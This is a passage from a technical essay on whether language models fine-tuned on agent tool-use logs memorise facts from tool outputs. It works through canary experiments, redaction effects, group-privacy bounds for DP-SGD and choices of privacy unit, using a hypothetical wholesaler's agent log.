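The models trained on visible codes learned to copy them from the input. When the input contained a different code, they wrote the new one every time for bank messages and 91.2% of the time for screen tasks. They had many examples to learn from, because at 128 appearances, canaries made up 46% of the training examples for the screen tasks.

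High exposure does not guarantee that the model will output the secret, so the team also checked what the models wrote. They trained four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, on the simpler task of rewriting emails. After 64 appearances with the code redacted, every model could write out all 64 codes, but none could write out any after 64 appearances with the code visible.

### Answers that need a conversion

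Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested inputs that contained the code in another form. One version wrote 2893 in binary, as 00101101001101. Another added each digit after the first to the one before it, kept only the last digit of each sum, and replaced the resulting digits with fruit names, so that 2893 became "cherry apple kiwi cherry". The code can be fully recovered from either version, but the model has to decode it.

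Exposure after this training, measured with the input hidden, was generally between that of visible and redacted codes. In the email task, the models still could not write out any of the codes after 64 appearances. Encoded inputs had therefore left a trace in the weights that was detectable by the ranking but not by the direct test.

The models mostly failed to learn the conversion. Two of them, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, learned which code went with which binary string. They recovered all 64 training codes when given the strings from training. Given 256 new strings, neither recovered a complete code, although they usually got the first digit right.

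On the screen tasks, harder conversions led to higher exposure. After four appearances, median exposure was at most 1.9 when the screen showed the characters in reverse order, and 3.05 when it showed each character shifted four places along the alphabet or the digits. Combining the shift with reversal in blocks of eight raised it to 8.76.

*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with invented job applications. Models with 70 million to 1 billion weights had to give each applicant's portal number, which could be derived from six details in the application using a rule the text never stated. When the rule was easiest, the models learned to derive the number and stored almost nothing. When it was harder, they never learned it and instead associated each number with the applicant's name and application number.

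For the wholesaler, rewording the memo is probably close to copying, because current models paraphrase well. The risk of memorization is higher if an answer gives a customer's discount but the tool output lists only the inputs to an unstated pricing formula, because remembering the discount may be easier than working out the formula.

### Absorption from text the model can see

A model is less likely to store a fact in its weights when the fact is present in its input, but it can still do so. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained models to extract applicants' email addresses, telephone numbers and home addresses from text that contained them word for word. They then removed the text and measured whether the models still favoured details from training over details from unseen applications. The models showed little such preference up to the point where loss on held-out data was lowest. The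 preference grew as training continued and levelled off after roughly ten times as many passes.

This seems to conflict with the canary results. The canary measure can detect a slight preference for a trained value, even if the model could never write it out, and the models tested with it were small. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that a model that has not yet learned to copy might memorise even a visible secret. Neither team tested which difference matters, so it would be unwise to assume that a visible memo is harmless however long training lasts.

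A tool output also contains details that the answer never uses, such as the customer's telephone number. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studied names that appear only in a model's inputs. The paper describes these names as absent from the training targets, which suggests the loss skipped them. The models read German hospital records and wrote follow-up plans. To test recall, the researchers gave a model the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first letter.

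A 1-billion-weight Llama model completed 15 different names correctly both before and after fine-tuning. The number rose from 22 to 25 for a 3-billion-weight model and fell from 41 to 29 for an 8-billion-weight model. How often a name occurred in the data explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the smallest model produced it. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more.

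### Timing and the company of other secrets

With redacted codes, exposure depends on when a code appears in training as well as how often. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on the same canaries eight times each, either early, in the middle or late in training. At a constant learning rate, median exposure was 3.68 for early canaries, 8.74 for middle ones and 13.29, the maximum, for late ones, which the model had less time to forget.

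Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, as many developers do, reversed the pattern. Early canaries then reached 8.76 and late ones only 1.32, because the late updates were too small to store much. If the wholesaler trained a model on its log in date order at a constant learning rate, the model would tend to learn the newest memos best. Random sampling, which private training needs anyway, spreads a fact's appearances over the whole run.

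The other canaries in the data can affect a code's exposure just as much. In bank messages, codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all canaries appeared four times, but their median reached the maximum when the data also included canaries that appeared more often. In the screen tasks, adding frequent canaries raised the exposure of codes that appeared once from 4.11 to 6.99.

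The order of the canaries also matters. In an email experiment, the team placed a second group of 64 repeated canaries shortly before or after the group they were measuring. Moving the second group from after to before raised exposure for 86% of the measured canaries. The team could not tell whether the earlier group helped the model store the measured codes or the later group interfered with them. In a single run, 512 different canaries that appeared once each did not produce the increase, so seeing the format was not enough.

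Whether a model learns one fact from an agent log may therefore depend on what else is missing. If a filter deletes thousands of values from tool outputs but leaves them in the answers, it could repeatedly train the model to recall missing details. It is untested whether this makes each detail easier to learn, as with the canaries.

### When redaction makes absorption more likely

Redacting a tool output but leaving the fact in the answer can make the model learn the fact more strongly. Suppose the wholesaler's filter deletes every document marked confidential. The memo, site list or calendar entry disappears from the 400 trajectories, but many of the final answers still say that Leeds closes on 30 June. Before the redaction, the model could copy the date from the tool output. Afterwards it has to produce the date from its weights, and up to 400 examples train it to do so.

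The model may also partly learn a fact that appears only once. An exposure of 4.11 after one appearance means that the code ranks about 1,160th among 20,000 candidates, which is far better than chance but not nearly high enough to recover the code. If the filter deletes a customer's home address from the order record but misses it in the agent's reply, the model may learn a little of the address from that one trajectory. A filter therefore has to treat the reply and the tool output together.

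The canary experiments show the direction of this effect but not its size for agent logs. The secrets were short random codes, and Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that more abstract facts about a person may behave differently. A closing date has far fewer plausible values than a random code, and it fits with other things a model may learn about the warehouse. All the experiments used supervised fine-tuning on single responses, so they did not cover runs in which an agent makes several tool calls and the same memo returns in successive requests. The tests also used a limited set of prompts, and others might recover codes that these missed.

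### Measurements from tool-use training

A direct way to measure how much an agent absorbs from tool outputs would be to switch off all its tools and ask it, before and after training, for facts that only the tools returned during training. No published study of tool-use or search agents appears to do this.

Testing without tools is essential because tools can hide what the weights contain. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forget facts about public figures. The model then scored 44.6 on questions about those facts without tools and 68.6 as an agent with tools.

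Testing the model before training matters just as much. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports results for models on four search-agent benchmarks with every search tool disabled. The models solved between 20.4% and 62.0% of the questions within four attempts, with an average of 38.9%. This knowledge could have come from any stage of their training, so a correct answer without tools does not show that an agent learned the answer from trajectories.

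The closest evidence for supervised training concerns tool names. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) tests agents after renaming a tool they had trained with. For a tool that calculates distances, the measure of calls to the old name rose from 7.9 before training to 22.0 after 800 steps of supervised training, compared with 8.4 after 40 steps of reinforcement learning. Agents usually read tool names from a list in their instructions, so supervised training seems to have stored a name in the weights that the model could have copied from the list. However, learning names that occur throughout the data is very different from learning a closing date, and the two kinds of training ran for different numbers of steps.

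Reinforcement learning rewards what the model itself writes. Suppose a task asks for a date that appears in a memo. If the model finds the memo and copies the date, the reward mostly strengthens the search, because the date was already nearly certain once the memo was in view. If the model guesses the date correctly without searching, the reward strengthens recall. Recall can only be strengthened this way if the model sometimes produces the right date unaided.

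Developers of search agents often mask retrieved text in reinforcement learning as well. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists Search-R1 and DeepResearcher as examples. *AdaSearch* (2025) found that the released Search-R1 model searched on every question, even those it could have answered from its own knowledge. Searching every time is wasteful for general knowledge, but the wholesaler wants it for warehouse closures.

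*MMSearch-R1* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning with a search tool, a model that reads images and text answered substantially more questions correctly without searching. The developers attribute this to better use of knowledge the model already had. The model may also have learned some facts from its searches, but the developers did not test separately for facts that only the searches had supplied.

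*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) supports the developers' explanation. In controlled experiments, researchers taught models new facts and then applied reinforcement learning. This improved recall even of facts left out of the reinforcement learning, if they had been frequent in the earlier data but the model had been unable to retrieve them. A model fine-tuned on the wholesaler's log might therefore fail a test for the Leeds date but reveal it after reinforcement learning on other questions.

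## Why example-level privacy does not rule out learning repeated facts

Differentially private training limits how much one trajectory can change the model, but it sets no limit for a fact that appears in many trajectories. Szep and colleagues point out that the definition measures privacy loss for each record separately, regardless of whether the same information appears in other records or in other users' data. If 400 trajectories contain the Leeds closing date, the limit applies to each of them, and their effects can add up.

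A simple program shows that the definition permits this. The program counts the trajectories that contain the statement that Leeds closes on 30 June, adds noise to the count and prints the date if the result is above 200. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, a standard choice for private counts, with scale 1/2. Removing one trajectory lowers the count by at most 1, so the program satisfies ε = 2 and δ = 0 for each trajectory. The probability that it fails to print the date is about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ when the true count is 400, and the probability that it prints the date is similarly small when the true count is 1.

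The program could also count users. With 150 users and a threshold of 75, it would satisfy ε = 2 for each user and still print the date practically every time. A privacy guarantee for each trajectory or user therefore cannot rule out that a trained model has learned the date. But DP-SGD is not a counting program, and the lack of a guarantee against learning the date does not mean the model will learn it.

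### Chaining the definition

*Group privacy* is the weaker guarantee that a private procedure gives to k records together. It follows from applying the definition k times. Let D₀ be the full log, D₁ the log without one of the k trajectories, D₂ the log without two of them, and so on. Write Pⱼ for the probability that training on Dⱼ produces a model in some set S. Each log differs from the next by one trajectory, so

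P₀ ≤ e^ε · P₁ + δ

P₁ ≤ e^ε · P₂ + δ

Substituting the second line into the first gives

P₀ ≤ e^(2ε) · P₂ + δ · (1 + e^ε)

and after k such steps

P₀ ≤ e^(kε) · P_k + δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

The sum in brackets equals (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1). Zhao and colleagues derive the rule in the same way but state it with the simpler, looser k · e^((k−1)ε), which was used earlier for a trajectory cut into 30 windows. At ε = 2 and k = 5, the looser form is about four times as large. The table gives the exact sum for ε = 2 and δ = 9 × 10⁻⁷ per trajectory.

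| Trajectories k | kε | Factor e^(kε) | Added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.0000009 |
| 5 | 10 | About 22,000 | 0.003 |
| 7 | 14 | About 1.2 million | 0.17 |
| 8 | 16 | About 8.9 million | 1.25 |
| 400 | 800 | About 10³⁴⁷ | Far above 1 |

Suppose that training without five particular trajectories has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that reveals some detail. With the five trajectories, the bound allows a chance of up to about 2.5%. If the chance without them were one in 10,000, the bound would be above 100% and so would not limit the chance at all.

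At k = 8, the added term alone is greater than 1. Since no probability exceeds 1, the inequality holds for any training procedure, private or not. The 400 trajectories with the closing date far exceed this number, and so do the 150 users if the same ε and δ apply to each user. To guarantee ε = 2 for all 400 trajectories together using this inequality, the wholesaler would need ε = 0.005 for each one.

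### Tighter accounting for DP-SGD

The chain of inequalities applies to any private procedure, so it cannot use the details of DP-SGD that the accountant uses. It starts from a single pair of ε and δ and takes the worst case at each inequality. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, instead calculates the guarantee for k records from the individual training steps. This is the same calculation as in the group accounting for users described earlier.

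The generic route and Ganesh's method give very different results for small groups. With 2,000 steps, q = 0.01, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Google's TensorFlow Privacy library, which used the generic route, returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more records. For nine records, Ganesh's method gave about nine times the ε of a single record. With his method, ε stayed nearly proportional to group size even when it was around 50.

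The infinite value came from a numerical problem. To guarantee δ = 10⁻⁶ for nine records at ε = 2 per record, the generic route needs a single-record δ about 10 million times smaller, according to the exact sum above. Lowering δ raises the single-record ε, which requires an even smaller δ, and this repeats until the software can no longer handle the numbers.

For five trajectories with ε = 2 each, the direct calculation would probably give an ε not far above 10, without the roughly 3,400-fold increase in δ that the generic rule requires at ε = 10. This helps someone whose data appears in a handful of records, but it does not help with the Leeds date. Ganesh treats k times the single-record ε as a lower limit for a group of k records, so 400 trajectories would have an ε of at least 800.

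A better privacy accountant cannot remove this problem. Ganesh shows that the group-privacy calculation is exact when k records have the same gradient of maximum length at every step and all other records have a gradient of zero. The k records then always push the weights in the same direction, so this worst case for group privacy is also an idealised model of a repeated fact.

The guarantee is exact assuming that an attacker sees the weights after every step. Ganesh expects that hiding the intermediate weights would improve the guarantee only slightly, if at all, for losses like those of neural networks. Hiding them can help in simpler cases. In an example from *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023), each record's gradient never changes, and ε over 128 steps falls from 0.806 to 0.291 when the analysis covers only the final result.

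### How repeated gradients outgrow the noise

Over many steps, the gradients from a repeated fact add up while the noise partly cancels. A rough, idealised calculation shows how strong this effect can be, though it is not an experimental result. It assumes that m trajectories contain the fact and that their clipped gradients all have the maximum length C and point in the same direction throughout training.

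On average, qm of these trajectories enter each step and push the sum of the gradients by qmC. Over T steps, the total push is

q · m · T · C

In any one direction, the noise has standard deviation σC per step. Positive and negative values partly cancel over time, so the standard deviation of the total noise in that direction is only

σ · C · √T

Dividing the push by the noise gives

ratio = q · m · √T / σ

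The clipping norm cancels because it scales both the push and the noise. A constant learning rate would cancel for the same reason.

The table uses q = 0.01, T = 1,000 and σ = 1, which are close to the settings that gave the wholesaler ε = 2 per trajectory. The last column gives the chance that an observer correctly guesses whether the group was in the training data. The calculation assumes that the observer knows the relevant direction and sees the total movement along it, and that both possibilities are equally likely beforehand.

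| Units that contain the fact | Total push | Noise in that direction | Ratio | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trajectory | 10C | 32C | 0.32 | 56% |
| 10 trajectories | 100C | 32C | 3.2 | 94% |
| 150 users | 1,500C | 32C | 47 | Practically 100% |
| 400 trajectories | 4,000C | 32C | 126 | Practically 100% |

The row for users assumes that training samples users instead of trajectories, also with a probability of 1% per step. The noise hides a single trajectory well, as the privacy guarantee requires, but it doesn't grow when more trajectories contain the fact, so it hides a large group badly.

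*One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (2023) supports this pattern with measurements. The researchers inserted artificial client updates, called canaries, and measured how closely the trained weights aligned with them. When a canary was presented more often during training, its effect was easier to detect and the estimated ε rose sharply. This held for both a language model trained on Stack Overflow posts and a model that recognises handwritten characters. The repeats came from the same canary taking part again, not from different people with the same fact, but in both cases the effects on the weights add up.

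The wholesaler could hide the 400 trajectories by adding far more noise, but it would need σ = 400 instead of 1 to bring their ratio down to 0.32. That much noise would also hide useful habits that only a few hundred trajectories show, such as how to handle a rare type of return. Whether the noise hides a pattern depends on how many trajectories share it, regardless of whether the company wants the model to learn it.

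### From a detectable push to a recalled fact

The ratio measures whether someone who knows where to look could detect the fact's influence on the weights, not whether the model can state the fact. For several reasons, a model might not learn a fact even when its ratio is high.

A trajectory's gradient covers every token that counts in the loss, including database queries and the wording of the answer. Only part of it raises the probability of the closing date. If that part is a fraction a of the clipped length, the ratio becomes

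a · q · m · √T / σ

If *a* were 1%, the ratio for the 400 trajectories would be about 1.3 instead of 126. This fraction should be especially small when the model can copy the date from the memo. It could rise a lot if a filter deletes the memo but leaves the date in the answer, so private training does not remove the risk from incomplete redaction.

Different wording also makes the gradients less similar. One trajectory includes the statement that Leeds will have closed, another includes the date, and a third includes only a recommendation of Doncaster. Their gradients add up where they support the same association but may differ elsewhere. Gradients are even less aligned across users, because on average only 2.7 of an affected user's 20 trajectories contain the fact. A ratio of 47 for the 150 users is therefore close to an upper limit.

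DP-SGD adds noise to every trained weight, and nearly all of this noise is at right angles to the push. For the LoRA matrices with 262,144 weights from the earlier example, the total noise after 1,000 steps would typically have a length of about 16,000C, which is four times the length of the push from all 400 trajectories. An observer who knows the direction of the push can ignore the noise in other directions, but that noise can still change the model's answers.

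Finally, the model has to assign 30 June a higher probability than any other date. Training may raise its probability from 0.3% to 10% without making it the most likely answer. A user who asks once would probably not get the date, but an attacker who compares the probabilities of all 365 dates might identify it.

### Invented facts at controlled frequencies

Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact has to occur before a privately trained model can recall it. They made up 30 facts, such as the capital or main export of an invented country, and trained GPT-2 on them. They split the facts into six groups of five, and each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times per pass through the data, depending on its group. Training lasted 15 passes, so the most frequent facts appeared 900 times in total.

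The researchers used a clipping norm of 1 and varied σ. They gave the model the beginning of a statement and recorded the probability it assigned to the correct ending. They counted a group as learned if this probability averaged at least 50% over its five facts. The table shows the results for the ordinary pre-trained GPT-2.

| σ | ε per appearance | Appearances per pass needed for learning |
|---|---|---|
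| 0 | No privacy | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1,311 | 7 or 30 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 13 | Not learned even at 60 |
| 1.0 | 6 | Not learned even at 60 |

For ε = 1,311, Ramesh and colleagues write in one sentence that the pre-trained model needed 30 appearances and in another that it needed 7. The second sentence gives 30 for a version of GPT-2 that started from random weights, so 7 may be the correct figure for the pre-trained model. The version with random weights learned nothing at any stronger level of privacy.

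Each appearance was a separate privacy unit, so a fact that appeared 60 times had a very weak formal guarantee, even at ε = 6 per appearance. The model still did not learn it, which is the clearest evidence that a model can fail to learn a fact even when the guarantee does not protect it.

The idealised ratio was high in these runs. One pass contained 580 lines and the average batch contained 64, so q was about 11%, and training took about 136 steps. Sixty copies give a ratio of 77 at σ = 1 and 110 at σ = 0.7, but GPT-2 did not learn the facts at either noise level. It did learn them at σ = 0.5, where the ratio is 154. The wholesaler's ratio of 126 falls between the 110 at which GPT-2 failed and the 154 at which it succeeded.

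However, no single ratio works as a threshold for recall, even within this experiment. If 7 appearances were enough at σ = 0.1, the model learned facts with a ratio of 90 at that noise level but did not learn facts with a ratio of 110 at σ = 0.7. If it needed 30 appearances at σ = 0.1, it failed to learn facts that appeared 15 times, with a ratio of 193, although a ratio of 154 was enough at σ = 0.5.

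The conditions also made learning difficult. With σ = 1 and batches of 64, the noise-to-batch ratio was about 0.016, or 16 times the wholesaler's. The researchers froze only the input embeddings, which leaves about 85 million trained weights if they used the smallest GPT-2. The noise in one averaged gradient would then have a typical length of about 144, while the averaged gradient could not be much longer than 1. All 30 facts used the same six sentence patterns, so learning one country's capital may have interfered with learning another's.

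Ramesh and colleagues conclude that models fine-tuned on sensitive data with meaningful privacy will probably not learn facts, because facts seldom occur often enough. A dataset of 580 lines is weak support for such a general claim. Their 50% probability threshold for counting a fact as learned is also stricter than an attacker would need. A model that gives the correct ending a probability of 20%, and every other ending less, would count as not having learned the fact.

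### Repeated canaries under DP-SGD

In ordinary training, repetition makes memorisation more likely, as Schwarzschild and colleagues confirm. A few studies of repeated canaries suggest that differentially private training can greatly reduce the effect of a small number of copies, but that the protection weakens as the number grows.

Li and colleagues inserted canaries 1, 10 or 100 times into a dataset of restaurant descriptions and fine-tuned GPT-2 on it at ε = 3. Each canary began with a fixed pattern for a restaurant's name, type and area and ended with about five random words from a list of ten, which allowed about 100,000 possible endings. An exposure near 17 meant that an attacker could probably extract the right ending. The researchers concluded that private training prevented unintended memorisation. For canaries inserted ten times, exposure was 1.32 with private training and 17.22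 without it.

The idealised calculation helps explain this result. If training made ten passes through roughly 42,000 examples, ten copies of a canary would have a ratio of about 5. An observer who knew the direction could detect a push of this size, but Ramesh and colleagues' model still failed to recall facts at far higher ratios.

*Wide Network Learning with Differential Privacy* (2021) reports how many copies of a canary it took for repetition to have a visible effect on another privately trained language model. The canaries were phrases of random words from a vocabulary of 1,000. With nine copies, the model ranked the canaries about the same as phrases it had never seen. Between nine and 15 copies, it began to rank them higher. The researchers connect this to group privacy and estimate from it that ε for one copy was between 0.07 and 0.11. These values are about 1/15 and 1/9, so the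 estimate seems to assume that repetition becomes visible when the number of copies times ε reaches about 1.

The two studies used different measures and levels of noise, so their results do not conflict. A slight increase in the probability a model assigns to a canary can show up in the canary's rank long before the model would write it out.

Real personal data gives less direct evidence. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) compares models fine-tuned without differential privacy and with ε = 8. How often an item occurred in the training data strongly predicted whether it leaked, and private training protected items made of many tokens. This shows that repetition matters for names and addresses as well as for artificial canaries, but not how many repetitions would overcome the noise at ε = 8.

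No published study appears to have tested DP-SGD on canaries that express the same secret in different words, the way the closing date appears in the wholesaler's log. Results from identical canaries could overstate or understate how well a model learns such a secret. Different wording makes the gradients less aligned, which should slow learning. But the trajectories share the fact and not the wording, so private training may remove the individual phrasings and keep the fact, in which case a test for copied sentences would not detect it.

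### Repeated documents in VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma Team trained at a much larger scale on a data mixture that could include a document up to seven times, and counted each repeated sequence as a separate privacy unit. For most sources, the number of copies was below three. If seven identical sequences each have ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the generic rule gives the group ε = 14 and a δ of about 0.00002. Including the text could therefore make an outcome about 1.2 million times as likely without violating the guarantee.

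The researchers then tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training text. They took about a million samples from different parts of the data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its continuation with the next 50 tokens. A continuation counted as exactly memorised if every token matched and as approximately memorised if it differed by at most 10%. They detected no memorisation of either kind in VaultGemma, but they detected some in every non-private Gemma model in the comparison, including Gemma 2, which has largely the same architecture and training recipe.

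The idealised calculation would predict this result. VaultGemma's sampling rate was so low that one copy of a sequence has a ratio of only 0.02, and seven copies have a ratio of 0.15. A sequence would need about 48 copies to reach a ratio of 1 and about 4,800 to reach a ratio of 100.

The test looked for long passages that match the training text, so it could not show whether the model had learned facts that many documents state in different words. VaultGemma answers some trivia questions correctly, and popular facts could easily appear in thousands of its 13 billion training sequences.

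Another comparison by Ramesh and colleagues suggests that VaultGemma learned such facts from its private training. On articles about recent AI products and related topics, the Wikipedia article supported 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 51.9% for the non-private Gemma 3 1B and 27.7% for the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2, which came out before most of these products existed. On the science articles, however, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2.

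Repetition is a plausible explanation for the difference between the two subjects. Far more web pages discuss an image generator such as DALL-E than drug delivery through hair follicles, one of the science topics. VaultGemma also benefited from several years of progress in model development, but this should have helped it with the science articles too. Ramesh and colleagues did not count how often each topic appeared in the training data, so the repetition explanation is untested.

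### Dataset size, batch size and the fact's share

GPT-2 failed to learn facts that made up a tenth of its training data, while VaultGemma appears to have learned facts that made up a tiny fraction of a percent. The calculation shows how both results are possible. Let s be the share of records that contain the fact, m/n, and let B be the expected batch size, qn. The ratio can then be written as

ratio = s · √T / (σ/B)

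The denominator is the noise-to-batch ratio, which was about 13,000 times lower for VaultGemma than for GPT-2 at σ = 1.

| | GPT-2 on invented facts, σ = 1 | Wholesaler | VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records in the data | 580 | 100,000 | About 13 billion |
| Expected batch size | 64 | 1,000 | 517,989 |
| Appearances of the text or fact | 60 | 400 | 7 |
| Share of the data | 10% | 0.4% | Less than one in a billion |
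| Noise-to-batch ratio | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.0000012 |
| Idealised ratio of push to noise | 77 | 126 | 0.15 |
| Outcome | Not learned | Not tested | No memorised passages detected |

A fixed number of copies has less effect in a larger dataset, because each copy enters a smaller share of the batches. This protects a document that appears seven times among billions. But a fact that makes up a fixed share of the data gains copies as the dataset grows, and the larger dataset also allows larger batches with relatively less noise.

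The wholesaler's repeated facts will probably behave like the second case. If it collects ten times as many trajectories, about 4,000 may mention the Leeds closure. If it also raises the batch size to 10,000, the sampling rate, σ, the number of steps and ε all stay the same, but the idealised ratio rises from 126 to about 1,265. Collecting more trajectories is probably the best way to make a private model more accurate, but it also helps the model learn facts that recur throughout the log.

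## Which unit to protect when facts cross trajectories and users

The wholesaler could try to extend its privacy guarantee to the Leeds closing date by choosing a larger unit. If all 400 trajectories belonged to one unit, removing that unit would remove the date, and the guarantee would limit how much the model could reveal about it. But using larger units means having fewer of them, and private training learns only what many units have in common.

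### The candidate units

The table adds a few assumptions to the example. Every trajectory has 30,000 tokens, every request is a separate task, the 5,000 employees work in 100 teams of 50, and one search tool returned all the documents that contain the date.

| Unit | What the neighbouring dataset lacks | Number of units | Does the guarantee cover the Leeds date? | What the model can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
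| Token window | One stretch of 1,024 tokens | About 3 million | No. Even a single run may contain it in several windows | Details found in very few windows |
| Trajectory | One run | 100,000 | No. 399 runs still contain it | Details of single orders, rare habits |
| Task | One request and every attempt at it | 100,000 | No. Other tasks lead to the same memo | Solutions to unusual tasks |
| User | One employee's 20 runs | 5,000 | No. It hides only whether a given employee was among the 150 | Habits of small groups of employees |
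| Team | One team's 1,000 runs | 100 | No. The 150 users come from at least three teams | Nearly everything |
| Organisation | The whole log | 1 | Yes | Everything |
| Document | Every run that read it | One per document | No. The memo, the site list and the calendar entry all contain it | Skills tied to a few popular documents |
| Tool | Every run that used it | A handful | Yes, if no other tool returned it | Nearly everything |
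| Single fact | Every trace of the fact | No natural count | Yes | Whatever would give the fact away |

The entries for teams and tools come from a rough calculation that uses the ratio of push to noise from the previous section, with ε = 2 and δ = 9 × 10⁻⁷ for each unit, and assumes that every unit takes part in every step. If N units push the weights in the same direction, the ratio is about 0.45 · N, whatever the number of steps. In the experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, GPT-2 failed to learn invented facts at a ratio of 110 and learned them at 154. As a crude estimate, then, a pattern has to recur in roughly 250 to 350 units before the model learns it.

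The threshold is about 300 whether the unit is a trajectory, a user or a team, but it rules out very different things in each case. A way of handling returns that appears in 400 trajectories would pass if the unit were a trajectory. If the unit were a user, about 300 employees would have to show it. If the unit were a team, no habit could pass at a company with 100 teams.

The Leeds date appears in 400 trajectories but in the records of only 150 users, so user-level privacy might keep it out of the model in practice. The guarantee does not ensure this, and the model would probably learn the date at a company with ten times as many employees.

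Using the task as the unit protects individual tasks rather than the people involved in them, although tasks look like a natural unit for agents. Zhao and colleagues describe their guarantee as covering individual training items, and a developer can derive from it a weaker guarantee for each person who contributed several items. For agents that serve a single person, Lin and colleagues list units within that person's history, such as an attribute or a time window. A time window would suit a secret that someone mentioned only in one week, but not a closing date that employees looked up for months.

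### When every run reads the same source

Suppose that the wholesaler has one knowledge base, that every run reads it, and that the company makes it the privacy unit because its confidential facts come from there. There is then only one unit. Removing it leaves an empty log, so the definition requires

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(∅) ∈ S] + δ

M(∅) is the result of running the training procedure on no trajectories. If that run has a 1% chance of producing a model that handles returns correctly, then at ε = 2 training on all 100,000 trajectories can raise the chance to at most 7.4%. This limit follows from the privacy definition, so no algorithm that satisfies the definition can avoid it.

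DP-SGD has the same limit. The whole log now contributes one clipped gradient per step, so the push is only 0.45 times the noise, even when the noise is measured only along the direction of the push. Across the 262,144 LoRA weights of the earlier example, the full noise vector would be more than 1,000 times as long as the push.

The company could keep the trajectories in the neighbouring dataset and let only their contents change. This does not help, because every run read the knowledge base, so the contents of every trajectory could change.

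Splitting the knowledge base into documents gives more units, but removing any one of them then leaves the date in the data. The split also violates ordinary DP-SGD's assumption that each training record belongs to one unit, because a run that reads ten documents belongs to ten.

### Trajectories that belong to several people

The same overlap arises with people. An email can contain private information about its sender and everyone who received it, but user-level training usually assigns it to the sender alone. In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) instead give each training example a list of all the people it belongs to. For one of the wholesaler's trajectories, the list might contain the employee who made the request, the customer whose order the database returned and the colleague who wrote the memo.

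They consider three kinds of neighbouring dataset:

- Under *example-level* privacy, the content of one example changes.
- Under *fixed-graph* privacy, the lists of people stay the same, but the content of every example that lists one particular person may change in any way.
- Under *node* privacy, a person disappears together with every example that lists her.

Node privacy is the strongest of these, but known methods for it would not scale to language models. Even a private count of the examples requires solving an optimisation problem with one variable per example, and training would require solving a similar problem for every weight at every step. Ganesh and colleagues therefore use fixed-graph privacy. With it, the wholesaler could tell a customer that replacing the text of every run that lists her would have left the model nearly the same.

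A privacy guarantee for each customer protects customers much better than one for each employee, but it depends on an accurate list of the customers mentioned in each run. Such lists are easier to make for email, which has address fields, than for photographs, where someone would first have to identify the faces. Agent logs fall somewhere in between, because an order record contains a customer number, while a free-text note may mention the same customer only as "the bakery in Hull". If a run's list omits a customer, the guarantee for that customer does not cover that run.

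Training also becomes harder, because user-wise DP-SGD averages each person's gradients, but here one gradient belongs to several people. Ganesh and colleagues instead use group accounting on a subset of the data in which nobody appears in more than k examples. Finding the largest such subset is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. They go through the examples in order, from those with the fewest people to those with the most, and keep an example if nobody in it already appears in k of the kept examples.

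A test of the rule used abstracts of research papers and treated each author as a person to protect. From about 1.7 million training abstracts, the rule kept 370,019 with a limit of two per author and 475,831 with a limit of three. An exact solver kept only about 1.3% more, so nearly all of the discarded abstracts were lost to overlap between authors rather than to the rule's shortcut.

The rule also favours papers with few authors. A small BERT model did noticeably better when trained on a random subset of the same size, with the same noise, than on the subset the rule selected. The gap was about as large as the loss from dividing ε by √2 or more. Choosing more papers with many authors did not solve this, because the subset became smaller and needed more noise.

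At the wholesaler, the selection would probably keep the simplest runs and tend to drop those that involve several customers and departments. With a limit of 20, it would discard 1,980 of the 2,000 runs in which a large customer appears. If the company put its shared knowledge base on every list, only 20 of its 100,000 runs would remain.

### Four hard cases

Suppose three support staff each opened a customer's order four times, so that 12 trajectories contain her address. With ε = 2 per trajectory, the generic rule for groups does not limit the combined effect of 12 trajectories. With ε = 2 per user, the group is only the three employees. If the model would reveal her address with a probability of one in a million without their logs, the bound allows about one in 2,200 with them. If the wholesaler records the customer on all 12 trajectories and protects her as one person, the bound is about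 8 in a million. Her customer number makes this practical, and she is the right person to protect because the address is hers rather than the employees'.

Suppose a team of fifty people shares one password for a supplier's website, and the agent reads it from a settings file. Removing one person's logs leaves the password in the logs of the other 49. Protecting the whole team as a unit would work if nobody else used the password, but with only 100 teams, the model would learn almost nothing. The wholesaler doesn't need a larger unit, because a password has one exact spelling and can be changed. It should search the log for the password, delete it from both tool outputs and answers, and replace it on the website.

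Forty employees ask the agent to move meetings, rewrite a rota or order flowers because a colleague is having chemotherapy. She is on leave, so she may have no trajectories of her own. User-level privacy hides each employee's contribution, but the model can still learn about her illness because so many of them mention it. Listing her as a user to protect on the affected trajectories would help where her name appears, but someone may write only that "she won't be back before autumn". Protecting her team as a unit fails as soon as a friend elsewhere in the company mentions the illness. The wholesaler can't be confident about where to draw the boundaries of any unit, so it would do better to keep such trajectories out of training.

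The agent reads the wholesaler's price list in 30,000 runs. The list is public on the company's website, but the wholesaler still wants the agent to look prices up because they change. Differential privacy is the wrong remedy for outdated answers, since a privacy unit large enough to hide the list would also prevent the agent from learning how employees use it.

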